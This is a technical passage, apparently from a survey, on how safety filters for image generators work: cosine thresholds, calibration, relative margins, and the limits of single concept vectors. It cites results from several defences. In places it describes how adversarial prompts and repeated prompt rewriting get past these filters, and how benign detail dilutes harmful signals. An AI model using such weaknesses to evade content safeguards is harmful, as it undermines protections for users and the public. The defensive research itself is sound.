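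To choose a threshold, Sakurai and colleagues tried a series of values. For each one, they measured how often the P4D prompts produced nudity and how FID changed on ordinary captions. Values from 0.18 to 0.20 worked well, a range of little more than one degree.

The two offsets in the invented example differ by 0.04, twice the width of this band, so a value tuned for "nudity" could work badly for another concept. T2S2 also uses 0.19 for cartoon characters and artists, which may partly explain why adding Picasso to the list damaged image quality so much. The hand-set thresholds in the Stable Diffusion checker allow for differences between phrases, but outsiders can't tell how its developers chose them.

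The sweep also used P4D and the COCO captions, which are also the test data for some of T2S2's main results. Tuning on test data makes a method look better than it is, because the best-scoring setting wins partly by chance. Suppose ten settings all have a true miss rate of 10 per cent, and a developer measures each on a separate sample of 150 prompts. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, and the best of the ten will on average appear to miss about 6 per cent. The bias is smaller when every setting is tested on the same prompts, as in an ordinary sweep, because their sampling errors are then correlated.

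The bias is probably modest for T2S2. Sakurai and colleagues also tuned the rank of the low-rank update on the same data, which adds to the bias, but the method did well on prompts used in neither sweep. On one such set, UnlearnDiffAtk, the detection rate fell from 0.570 to 0.049. Sakurai and colleagues could still easily have chosen both settings on one half of the prompts and reported results on the other, as Sharma and Saxena did with every direction and coefficient in their study.

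A sweep can also stop too early. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues use a threshold on the cosine similarity between noise patterns to decide when during sampling their safety correction takes over. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the share of unsafe images from 49.4 to 32.4 per cent. The best value was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

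### Weighing misses against false alarms

With labelled examples, a developer can measure both error rates at every threshold and then decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an output with a given score is harmful, and let a miss cost R times as much as a false alarm. Releasing the output has an expected cost of pR, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is cheaper when

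p > 1 / (1 + R)

If missing a harmful output is 10 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any output with more than a 9 per cent chance of being harmful. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 1 per cent. The developer should set the threshold at the score where the measured share of harmful outputs crosses the chosen cut-off.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives error rates that can illustrate the calculation. The paper's filter stops a ball in a simulated maze before it hits a wall or a block. Its score comes from a small trained classifier instead of a cosine, but the threshold is chosen the same way. About 168 of every 1,000 actions in the data were hazardous. The penalties below are totals per 1,000 actions, counting each refused safe action as 1.

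| Target miss rate | Safe actions refused | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 28.0% | 236 | 267 |
| 0.5% | 24.7% | 214 | 290 |
| 1% | 20.5% | 187 | 339 |
| 2% | 16.1% | 168 | 470 |
| 5% | 11.4% | 179 | 935 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 228 | 1,740 |
| 20% | 4.4% | 373 | 3,397 |

When a miss is weighted ten times more heavily, the miss rate at the threshold with the lowest expected loss falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A developer who picks a threshold because it "looks balanced" has implicitly chosen a value of R, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, perhaps without knowing what that value is.

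### What rare harms do to the numbers

The calculation also depends on how common harmful outputs are. Suppose a service generates a million images, one in a thousand of them harmful, and its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 29,970 | 969,030 | 999,000 |
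| Total | 30,920 | 969,080 | 1,000,000 |

The filter blocks about 30,000 benign images and lets 50 harmful ones through. Only about 3 per cent of the blocked images are harmful. If the same filter were run on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign images, 97 per cent of the images it blocked would be harmful. Many published evaluations use a far higher proportion of harmful examples than a real service would see, so their precision figures are a poor guide to precision in deployment.

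Suppose a lower threshold would catch 97.5 per cent of the harmful images but double the false-alarm rate to 6 per cent. The service would stop 25 more harmful images and block another 29,970 benign ones, or about 1,200 for each extra harmful image stopped. That may be worthwhile for images of child abuse but is hard to defend for cartoon characters. For half of all blocks to be correct without catching fewer harmful images, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of just under 0.1 per cent. An easier remedy is to send the 30,920 images flagged at the original threshold to a slower and more accurate check.

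### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration starts from the miss rate α that the developer is willing to accept. The developer collects n harmful outputs that were not used to build the rule and computes each one's similarity to the concept vector. Let k be α(n + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the k-th lowest of these similarities, and the rule blocks every output whose similarity is at least that high.

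With 199 harmful images and a target of 5 per cent, k is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest similarity. If a new harmful image comes from the same source as the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The image gets through only if its score is among the lowest ten, and the probability of that is 10/200, or 5 per cent. This result requires exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases are equally likely to appear in any order. It holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of encoder.

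The 5 per cent miss rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. For any one set of 199 independent images, the threshold's true miss rate will be between about 3.5 and 6.5 per cent roughly two times in three. Lower targets need more examples, at least 99 for a miss rate of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

The bound covers only misses, so a score unrelated to harm would also satisfy it by blocking about 95 per cent of all inputs.

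*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal calibration to set a cosine similarity threshold in a robot's safety filter. A user gives the robot an image of a situation to avoid, such as objects lying in one part of a table. The robot overrides any action that would lead to a state too similar to the one in the image. The researchers calibrate the threshold on the cosines between paired images that count as similar.

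The similarity labels in the calibration set determine how large the forbidden region is. In a car simulation, Agrawal and colleagues made three calibration sets, which counted two images as similar if the car's positions were within 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres of each other, respectively. The car's closest approach to the forbidden position then averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. They could switch between these settings without retraining the filter.

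Calibration could not make up for a poor similarity measure. AnySafe passes the encoder's output through a small network trained to make cosine similarity reflect the distance between positions. The filter's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe ones) was 0.942 with this network and 0.755 with the raw embeddings. On a real robot arm, raw similarities from the frozen encoder DINOv2 also gave a poor safety signal. With the trained network, the objects that the arm was sweeping came too close to the forbidden region less than 2 per cent of the time.

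AnySafe guarantees its miss rate only on average over pairs of images, so the rate for a particular forbidden image could be much higher than the target. An image generator with a single threshold calibrated on a mixture of concepts would have the same problem. Calibrating each concept separately solves this but requires a set of harmful examples for each. AnySafe also applies its threshold to a learned forecast of how similar future states will become, and Agrawal and colleagues assume the forecast's errors are small.

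Mootz and colleagues show that a filter can meet its overall target while missing many hazards of one kind. In their maze, one version of the filter used embeddings from an encoder trained to predict the ball's movement. The encoder's input images showed the block, but its embeddings kept almost no information about it. At a target of 2 per cent, the filter missed 1.8 per cent of all hazards, as the theory predicts, but 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block. Collisions with walls were common enough to keep the average low. With a separate encoder trained on safety labels, the filter missed only 2.9 per cent of block hazards, and the share of safe actions it refused fell from 30.2 to 16.1 per cent.

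They also propose a way to compare encoders before choosing any threshold. It sorts labelled examples into cells of similar embeddings and similar actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no known hazard must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. The share of safe actions refused this way was 96 to 97 per cent for the first encoder and 44 to 46 per cent for the safety encoder. The actual filters refused far fewer because a trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell. The safety encoder still did best both by this measure and by the filters' actual refusals.

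Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for an image generator. A calibration set made from last year's prompts may not represent this year's users or a new version of the model, and it certainly doesn't represent someone who keeps rewriting a prompt until the filter fails. The maze study has a mild form of this problem, since Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and had not yet extended the bound to the actions a planner chooses.

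### Relative margins

A relative margin replaces the absolute similarity with a comparison between a harmful anchor h and a benign anchor b:

m(x) = cos(x, h) − cos(x, b)

The rule forbids x if the margin m(x) exceeds a cut-off γ, often near zero. Using a margin suits contrastive encoders because they are trained to rank captions for the same image. If the anchors are "a nude person" and "a clothed person", the similarity that comes from simply showing a person contributes to both cosines and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The offset from the modality gap also largely cancels out if the two phrases have similar coordinates along the gap direction.

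The following invented scores compare the two rules, with an absolute threshold of 0.19 and γ = 0:

| Image | "A nude person" | "A clothed person" | Margin | Absolute rule | Relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude figure in a crowded scene | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.03 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Portrait in swimwear | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Mountain landscape | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | Allowed | Forbidden |

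The relative rule misclassifies only the landscape. The landscape resembles neither phrase, so the sign of its margin is close to arbitrary. If the rule also required a minimum similarity to the harmful anchor, say 0.15, it would classify all three correctly.

The third error follows from the geometry. For vectors of length 1, the margin equals x · (h − b), so a rule with one harmful anchor h and one benign anchor b still describes a single cap on the sphere. The cap is centred on the direction from b to h, which is the reverse of a safety direction, and it covers half the sphere at γ = 0. Every image falls either inside or outside the cap, even if it has nothing to do with either anchor.

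The choice of benign anchor also matters. "A clothed person" is useful for nudity because it cancels much of what the harmful phrase has in common with ordinary portraits, whereas "a photo" would cancel very little of it. If the benign anchor is too close to the harmful one, both cosines rise and fall together and the margin is mostly noise.

### TIDIER's margin during sampling

TIDIER, which Kaippilly Mana and colleagues released in November 2026, uses a relative margin to catch hateful images while a diffusion model is generating them. It targets harms that come from a combination of ordinary things, such as a member of a religious minority shown beside explosives. Its library contains 49 hateful concepts, each with a neutral counterpart, and a set of safe contexts. If v is the embedding of the current preview, the margin is

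m = (highest cosine between v and any harmful prototype) − (highest cosine between v and any safe prototype)

A prototype is a stored vector for one concept. The formula takes the highest score on each side, so the forbidden region is no longer a single cap. It contains every preview for which at least one harmful prototype scores more than γ above all the safe ones. Adding a safe prototype can therefore only shrink the region, and adding a harmful one can only enlarge it. The highest of many scores also tends to exceed the highest of a few, so a developer who adds prototypes to one side may need to choose γ again.

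The program checks the preview at step 46 of 50. If the harmful score or the margin is too high, it returns to step 18 and continues with a repaired prompt, sometimes blending in a neutral reference image. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues chose the late check because harmful and safe pictures were hard to tell apart earlier. T2S2 checks for nudity only in the first 10 of its 28 steps. A nude body may be visible sooner than a hateful relationship between a person and an object.

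Two features of TIDIER weaken the comparison between harmful and safe scores that its margin relies on. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues consider the raw cosine too noisy, so in practice the harmful score also includes evidence from the prompt and from related concepts in the library. The safe score is still a plain cosine, so the two scores are no longer on the same scale. The harmful prototypes also come from both sides of the modality gap, since 34 concepts use averaged image embeddings and the other 15 use text embeddings. Sharma and Saxena found that when images and texts are ranked together, the gap direction tends to sort them by type before meaning. An image preview will therefore probably score higher with the 34 image-based prototypes, and TIDIER may fail to match it to the 15 text-based ones.

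LlavaGuard, which shares no components with TIDIER, rated the toxicity of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 0.28 without a defence and 0.10 with the full method. On SDXL the score fell only from 0.31 to 0.21. Most of the improvement came from rewriting prompts before generation, which by itself reduced the scores to 0.16 and 0.24. The margin check and the repairs reduced them by a further 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.03 on SDXL. Monitoring raises the time per SDXL image from 16.1 to 16.4 seconds when nothing triggers a repair, but an image that needs one takes 28 seconds.

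## What is lost when one vector stands for a varied concept

Violence can mean a gunfight, a riot or a wounded body, and pictures of the three have little in common. A developer who represents violence with one concept vector assumes that the embeddings of all three kinds of picture lie close to it. Many safety rules depend on this assumption. For example, SafeDiffusion-R1 averages its unsafe phrases into a single direction, and SAFREE pools its phrases into a single subspace.

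Researchers often call such concepts "multimodal". In statistics, this means that a concept's examples form several separate clusters in the embedding space, because a mode is a peak in a distribution. In machine learning, the word can also describe a concept that appears in both images and text, since a modality is a type of data. Averaging causes problems in both cases, but the problems caused by clusters are more serious.

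### What a centroid does to separate clusters

Suppose a concept has k modes, represented by vectors m₁ to m_k of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Their centroid is c = (m₁ + … + m_k) / k. The dot product of m₁ with c is 1/k, because m₁ · m₁ = 1 and all the other products are zero. The length of c is 1/√k, so

cos(m₁, c) = (1/k) / (1/√k) = 1/√k

Each mode's similarity to the centroid is 0.71 with two modes, 0.5 with four and 0.25 with 16. To catch all of them, the developer has to lower the threshold as the number of modes grows, which enlarges the cap.

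Real embeddings are concentrated in a cone, so the modes won't be at right angles. If every pair of modes has a cosine of ρ, each mode's similarity to the centroid is √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k). With 16 modes and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.73, compared with 0.25 for modes at right angles. But harmless embeddings lie in the same cone. One with a cosine of 0.5 to every mode scores 0.69 against the centroid, only 0.04 less than the harmful modes. If examples are compared with the nearest mode instead, a harmful example at the centre of its cluster scores 1 and the harmless one scores 0.5.

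Ranking pictures by their closeness to a centroid can also put a harmless picture above every harmful one. In an invented example, all the embeddings lie in a plane, and the developer has two anchors, a gunfight at 60 degrees and an open wound at −60 degrees. Their centroid points along 0 degrees.

| Picture | Angle | Cosine with the centroid | Highest cosine with either anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
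| Gunfight | 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Open wound | −60° | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gunfight seen from a distance | 40° | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Medic bandaging a soldier | 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the centroid rule blocks only the medic. Lowering the threshold below 0.5 blocks all four pictures, including the medic, so no threshold works. A rule that keeps the two anchors separate and forbids any picture with a cosine above 0.9 to either one classifies all four correctly. It allows the medic because the medic is 60 degrees from both anchors, and each forbidden region extends only about 26 degrees from its anchor.

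### Lost spread and uneven sampling

Averaging also discards how varied the examples were. Two anchors at 10 and −10 degrees have a centroid in the same direction as two at 60 and −60, so at a threshold of 0.9 both concepts get the same forbidden region. That region contains both anchors of the first pair but neither of the second.

The missing information is in the length of the mean vector, which is 0.98 for the narrow pair and 0.5 for the wide one. Cosine similarity ignores length. Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Diversity*, show what this does to the score. For an image x and anchors v₁ to v_k, all of length 1, with mean v̄,

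cos(x, v̄) = (average of cos(x, vᵢ)) / ‖v̄‖

The more the anchors differ, the shorter v̄ is, and the more dividing by its length inflates the score. A centroid threshold of 0.9 requires an average similarity of 0.89 to the narrow pair but only 0.45 to the wide pair. A developer who uses the same threshold for every concept will therefore accept much weaker evidence for the varied ones.

A centroid also lies closer to whatever the developer sampled most. With nine anchors at 60 degrees and one at −60, the centroid points along 54 degrees. The common form has a similarity of 0.99 to the centroid and the rare form −0.41, so the rule in effect does not cover the rare form. Lists of examples tend to be skewed in this way because people and language models produce typical cases first.

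CLIP shows a similar weakness with harmless objects. In tests by Moayeri and colleagues with one vector for the class, it recognised 97.3 per cent of typical pears but only 45.2 per cent of peeled ones and 30.3 per cent of puréed ones. A more specific phrase often improved the results. Adding "molten" to "cake", for instance, raised the average precision (a measure of how well a score ranks the right images first) by over 40 points for molten cakes. Much of the information was already in the embeddings but was missing from the single vector.

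### How varied harm categories are

These losses matter only if real harms are as scattered as they are in the examples. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) measured how scattered harms are in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They asked a language model for 30 words or short phrases in each of seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence.

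Their first measure was the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of embeddings really uses. It starts from the share p_j of the set's total squared length that lies along each of its main directions, and equals

exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)

Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. Single harm categories had an effective rank of around 22, and all seven categories pooled together had one of 187.

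After centring, 30 embeddings can span at most 29 directions and 210 at most 209, so both results are fairly close to their maximums and would probably rise with longer lists. Almost any list of assorted words might give similar results, which makes the numbers less striking than they seem. They do show that a few directions can't summarise the lists.

A comparison between categories is better evidence. Park and colleagues built a small subspace for each category and measured the overlap between pairs, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Pairs of harm categories overlapped by 0.028 on average, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories. Groups of dog breeds, which are related, averaged 0.076. Geometrically, the harm categories therefore look more like a mixed collection than a single family.

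The subspaces also depended heavily on which words were chosen. Those built from two separate five-term lists for the same harm had an average overlap of only 0.342, which rose to 0.563 with ten-term lists. Harmless categories were about as unstable, so the problem applies to short anchor lists in general.

Pooling didn't help with harms the developer had left out. Park and colleagues built a subspace from six categories and found that it captured far less of the seventh than of those six. Adding more directions didn't close the gap.

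A larger region also includes more of the harmless terms that lie nearby. The team trained a linear classifier to separate the harmful terms from unrelated harmless ones. Such a classifier compares every embedding with one learned vector, so its results show roughly what a single trained vector can achieve. It flagged 94.5 per cent of harmful terms that were not in its training data and 3.4 per cent of unrelated harmless terms. But it also flagged 27.0 per cent of harmless terms close to a harm, which came from subjects such as combat sports, military history and emergency medicine.

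Some of those false alarms come from the word lists. "Bleeding" appears in the harmful list under self-harm and in the harmless list under emergency medicine, so any rule that gives each embedding one label will misclassify one of the two entries. Other terms, such as "explosion" and "knife", are hard to label as harmful or harmless without context. Whole prompts would supply that context, so the false alarm rate for real requests could be quite different. Still, a few bad entries can't explain an eightfold difference between near and distant terms. Evaluations that test only unrelated harmless prompts will miss most of the false alarms.

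### When one harm's direction works against another

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests how pooling affects images generated with SLD. By default, SLD describes harms in one text that combines 20 keywords from seven categories. The researchers ran SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts and varied the keywords. The table gives the share of images that an automatic detector classified as harmful.

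| Keywords given to SLD | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (SLD off) | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, guidance using only the keywords for sexual content nearly eliminated harmful images. Adding the keywords for the other six categories brought most of those images back, and using the hate keywords alone produced more harmful images than using no guidance.

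Both effects can follow from simple vector arithmetic. Suppose the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (−0.2, 0.98). Subtracting the hate vector to push an image away from hate also moves it 0.2 units towards sexual content. The average of the two directions is (0.4, 0.49), so subtracting the average moves the image only 0.4 units away from sexual content, compared with 1 unit when the sexual content vector is subtracted alone. SLD doesn't literally average its keywords, since the text encoder reads them as one text, but Xiang and colleagues compared the combined direction with those of the separate categories and found that it retained little of the sexual direction.

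The weakening is better established than the reversal. The rise from 67.2 to 72.4 per cent is a difference of 26 images out of 500. The team found the rise again when it repeated the test with SAFREE (72.6 per cent), but on Stable Diffusion 3 the hate keywords made almost no difference (50.2 per cent, compared with 51.0 without guidance).

The damage from pooling depended heavily on the wording and the model. When all seven categories were combined, SLD left 48.8 per cent of the images from sexual prompts harmful with the default keywords, 42.9 per cent with only the category names, and 25.8 per cent with 42 more specific words. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figure was 18.2 per cent. SAFREE did worst, at 63.0 per cent, barely below the rate without any defence.

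The loss was much smaller for violent prompts. Using all seven categories together cut harmful images to 13.6 per cent, and even unrelated keywords reduced them. The default list contains "blood", "weapons", "brutality" and "cruelty" as well as "violence", so the combined text may lean towards violence, as a centroid leans towards its most heavily sampled mode.

### Several anchors and a maximum

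The most direct remedy is to store one vector per mode, as if each were a separate concept, and compare the highest similarity with the threshold. This replaces one large cap with several small ones, but every anchor adds its own false alarms. If each of 16 anchors wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless images, and the errors are independent, the rule blocks 7.7 per cent of them. Real anchors for one concept overlap, so the total would be lower, but a developer who adds anchors will usually have to raise the threshold.

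A developer must also find the modes. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) find them automatically in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. For each broad harm, they write 400 prompts and a copy of each with the harmful part removed. They generate four images from every prompt, embed them with CLIP and subtract the embeddings of the harmless images from those of the matching harmful ones. This should remove most of what each pair has in common, such as the setting. They then sort the differences into 16 groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and use the centroid of each group as a "prototype". When a user enters a prompt, the program finds the closest prototype and, if the similarity is high enough, steers the image away from that prototype alone.

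On the ordinary prompts of I2P, a classifier flagged 5.2 per cent of images as inappropriate, down from 35.6 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for SAFREE. On the adversarial prompts of P4D, the attack success rate fell from 91.3 to 14.5 per cent, compared with 38.0 per cent for SAFREE. Image quality fell further than with SAFREE, with an FID of 45.1 against 36.3 (lower is better).

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128 for sexual and for shocking content. Removal improved as the number rose to about 16, but the images matched their prompts less well. With more prototypes, the match partly recovered and safety improved little further.

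Another problem appeared when the team looked up the words closest to each prototype. Most of the clusters for sexual content made sense, covering themes such as nudity, lingerie and pin-up photography, but one seemed to be noise. For illegal activity, five of the 16 were about graffiti and street art. One prototype for violence was closest to "bartender" and "waitress", one for harassment to "smiles" and "joyful", and one for shocking content to "nollywood", "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth". The similarities were low, at 0.09 or less in the last case, so the words may describe these clusters poorly. Even so, a rule built on such prototypes could suppress harmless pictures of particular groups of people, and a developer should inspect every cluster before using it.

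People can define the modes instead. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) divides each harm into "families", such as naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. Each family has a few harmful keywords, example images and safe alternatives. The method averages these within each family but not across families. During generation, it matches each part of the image to the family it most resembles and pushes that part from the family's harmful average towards its safe average.

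To measure the value of the families, they also ran the method with all of a category's families averaged into one vector. A vision-language model judged 60 images per category and counted fully and partly safe ones as successes:

| Category | Separate families | One pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Shocking content | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Violence | 88.3% | 85.0% |
| Hate | 66.7% | 58.3% |
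| Harassment | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Self-harm | 58.3% | 46.7% |
| Illegal activity | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Average | 73.6% | 67.6% |

The differences total 25 images out of 420, and the largest in any row is seven out of 60, for self-harm. Each row alone is therefore weak evidence, but the pooled vector did no better in any row, and it fell furthest behind where the harm has no typical appearance.

Kil and colleagues use one pooled vector to decide when to start steering. They argue that rough detection needs only the general meaning of the harm, whereas the correction has to match its form. This is reasonable for a trigger, because a false alarm does limited damage if the later steps change only the parts that resemble a family of harms. It would be a poor argument for a filter, because a false alarm would block the whole image.

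Their method also worked well with a long list of harms. When it had to remove all seven at once, its average success rate fell only from 73.6 to 73.1 per cent, while SAFREE's fell from 54.5 to 41.9. T2S2's protection against nudity also weakened when its list grew to four concepts.

A rule can also average several of the highest similarities instead of using only the maximum. Moayeri and colleagues store hundreds of phrases per class and average the top 16. Across eight datasets and two encoders, accuracy rose from 73.2 to 74.8 per cent, and from 33.1 to 35.8 per cent on the hardest fifth of the subgroups. Using only the closest phrase helped unusual examples most but lowered overall accuracy, because one unreliable phrase could decide the outcome. A safety rule has the same weakness if a single badly chosen anchor is enough to block an image.

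### Anchors from both images and text

When a concept has both images and phrases as examples, averaging their embeddings together is risky because of the modality gap. Two images normally have a much higher cosine similarity than an image and a phrase.

Suppose a picture of a riot has a cosine of 0.25 with the phrase "a riot" and 0.70 with an example photograph of one, while a picture of a quiet street has cosines of 0.15 and 0.60. If the phrase and the photograph have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, the riot picture has a cosine of 0.60 with their centroid and the street picture has 0.47. A threshold of 0.19, which worked well for the phrase alone, would then block the street picture. Using the higher of the two original cosines fails too, because the photograph's cosine is always higher and the phrase never affects the result.

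The simplest solution is to give each type of anchor its own threshold. Kil and colleagues do something similar. They measure how strongly each part of the image responds to a family's keywords and, separately, to its example images. They convert both results to a scale from 0 to 1 before taking the larger.

The example images and the keywords caught different harms. Without the example images, the average success rate fell from 73.6 to 65.0 per cent, with the largest losses on self-harm (58.3 to 35.0) and violence (88.3 to 71.7). Without the keywords, it fell to 65.7, mostly because of drops on harassment (63.3 to 40.0) and illegal activity (46.7 to 31.7). Kil and colleagues suggest that example images help when a prompt hints at a harm without naming it, and keywords help when the harm has no clear visual sign. An average over both types would blur this difference.

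Cai and colleagues avoid mixing the two. They find their prototypes among image embeddings, then search for a sequence of artificial text tokens whose embedding points as closely as possible in the same direction. The generator can take this sequence in place of a prompt. The gap limits how close the match can be, and they report the final images but not how close the match was.

### Choosing one category at each step

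Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), keeps one direction per category and never combines them. At every denoising step, the program computes the network's response to the user's prompt and to each category's keywords, and subtracts the response to no text from each. It picks the category whose result has the highest cosine similarity to the prompt's, then applies SLD with that category alone. The choice can change from step to step as the image takes shape. For SAFREE, the program picks the category whose subspace captures the largest part of the prompt.

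CASG reduced harmful images on all four test sets. With SLD, the rate fell from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent on I2P and from 25.2 to 9.8 per cent on T2VSafetyBench, with no loss of image quality. With SAFREE, the rates on the same two sets fell less, from 20.0 to 18.9 per cent and from 41.5 to 37.5 per cent. A version in which GPT-4o chose the category once, from the prompt, had rates of 11.6 and 12.3 per cent on these sets with SLD, but 20.1 per cent on a third set, compared with 9.8 per cent for CASG.

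Better keywords could have achieved much of the largest gain. Replacing SLD's keywords with synonyms lowered its rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2 to 14.8 per cent without CASG. Adding CASG then lowered it only to 10.6 per cent.

The method also adds time, because the denoising network has to run one extra time per category at every step. With seven categories, SLD's time per image rose from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds. SAFREE needs only a few extra projections of the prompt and took 3.98 seconds instead of 3.9.

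Choosing a single category is risky because the choice may be wrong, and mismatched directions did little or nothing for sexual prompts in the earlier experiment. Park and colleagues tested CASG on the adversarial prompts of Ring-A-Bell. It lowered the attack success rate from 0.646 to 0.481 for SLD but raised it from 0.278 to 0.722 for SAFREE. Park and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and their result conflicts with Xiang and colleagues' findings on other prompts. One possible explanation is that the odd strings of words in the Ring-A-Bell prompts cause a method that uses only the text to choose the wrong category.

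### Correcting towards a matched harmless phrase

Park and colleagues' alternative, Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation (CALM), adds information about where a harmful prompt should go. It pairs each of their 210 harmful terms with a harmless one that is somehow related: "nudity" with "portrait", "hanging" with "hammock", "shooting" with "photography". For each pair, the program computes the prompt's relative margin mᵢ, its similarity to the harmful term minus its similarity to the harmless one. It combines the 30 margins in each category into one score with a "smooth maximum":

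s = γ · log(average of exp(mᵢ / γ)), with γ = 0.1

A very small γ would make s close to the maximum margin, and a large γ would make it close to the average. At γ = 0.1, s can be nearer the average. For example, if one margin is 0.2 and the other 29 are zero, the maximum is 0.2, the average is 0.007 and s is 0.019. If the other 29 are slightly negative, s can be negative too, and the program then ignores the category even though one anchor matches well. CALM may therefore still miss a rare form of a harm.

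The program selects up to three categories with positive scores, and leaves the prompt alone if there are none. For each selected category, it averages the differences between harmful and harmless embeddings into a direction q of length 1. It then changes every token h for which

q · h + 0.05 ‖h‖ > 0

and moves it just far enough to make the left-hand side zero. If q = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the length of h is 5 and the new token is (−0.25, 4). Plain projection would give (0, 4), so CALM goes slightly further, to the harmless side. A second correction does much the same to the network's noise predictions during the first 30 per cent of the steps.

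| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.962 | 24.53 |
| SLD | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.936 | 28.93 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.284 | 0.603 | 26.44 |
| CALM | 0.076 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 24.68 |

These attack success rates are much lower than those of the two pooled methods, with almost no change in FID. Generating an image took 7.7 seconds instead of 5.5. The gains were smaller on FLUX.1, where the success rate on Ring-A-Bell fell from 0.734 to 0.430. The attack tests all concern nudity, but CALM also did well across the seven harm categories. On 379 I2P prompts, the average rate of harmful images fell from 0.378 to 0.159 when one vision-language model was used to judge them. When another was used, CALM was about level with a strengthened version of SLD.

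It is less clear that CALM succeeds because it treats different harms locally. In a small test with 30 prompts at a time, projecting out one pooled subspace gave an attack success rate of 0.456, compared with 0.067 for CALM, but the two methods differ in several ways. Letting CALM use all seven categories instead of at most three also gave 0.067, and in another test, removing three quarters of the anchor pairs made no clear difference. CALM also still uses only one averaged direction per category. Much of the benefit may come from pairing each harmful phrase with a harmless one.

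### When one vector is enough

According to Moayeri and colleagues, a single vector can represent a class when it captures features that every member has and other classes lack. A cartoon character comes close to this, because its artists draw it to be recognisable in every scene. T2S2 removed cartoon characters completely with one vector each, made from the character's name. Cai and colleagues used two prototypes for a character and one for an artist's style, compared with 16 for a broad harm, but they tested the effect of changing the number of prototypes only on the broad harms.

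Nudity is a borderline case. Bare skin is a fairly consistent visual feature, and T2S2 did well with the single word "nudity". Kil and colleagues lost nothing by pooling their families for sexual content. But Cai and colleagues needed about 16 prototypes to remove "sexual" content effectively, perhaps because their category included lingerie, pin-ups and erotic art. So the number of vectors a developer needs depends on how broadly the policy defines the harm.

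Before deployment, a developer can test whether one vector is enough to represent the concept by collecting varied harmful examples, including unusual ones, and harmless examples that resemble them. If nearly all the harmful examples are closer to the centroid than the harmless ones, one vector is probably enough. If not, the harmful examples farthest from the centroid show which forms of the concept need their own anchors.

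## Harmful outputs that the distance fails to register

A distance rule will miss some harmful outputs even if the developer has listed every harm and stored a vector for each of its forms, and even if nobody is optimising against the encoder. It misses some because an embedding compresses a whole scene into one direction. It misses others because the harm depends on distinctions that the encoder barely represents, or on facts that the output doesn't contain.

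### Dilution by benign detail

Filters usually embed the whole image, so everything in the picture affects the direction of the vector. Suppose an image's embedding is v = c + 3b, where c is the concept vector, b is a benign direction perpendicular to it, and both have length 1. The dot product c · v is 1 and the length of v is √(1² + 3²) = √10, so

cos(v, c) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

Without the benign component, the cosine with c would be 1. Adding that component turns the vector 72 degrees away from c but leaves the harmful component the same size.

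Real scores start much lower than 1 and also fall more slowly, because benign images have some similarity to the concept too. Suppose an explicit picture has a cosine of 0.25 with "nudity", a busy street has 0.12, and the two pictures have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. If an embedding combines them with weights 1 and w, its cosine with "nudity" is

(0.25 + 0.12w) / √(1 + w + w²)

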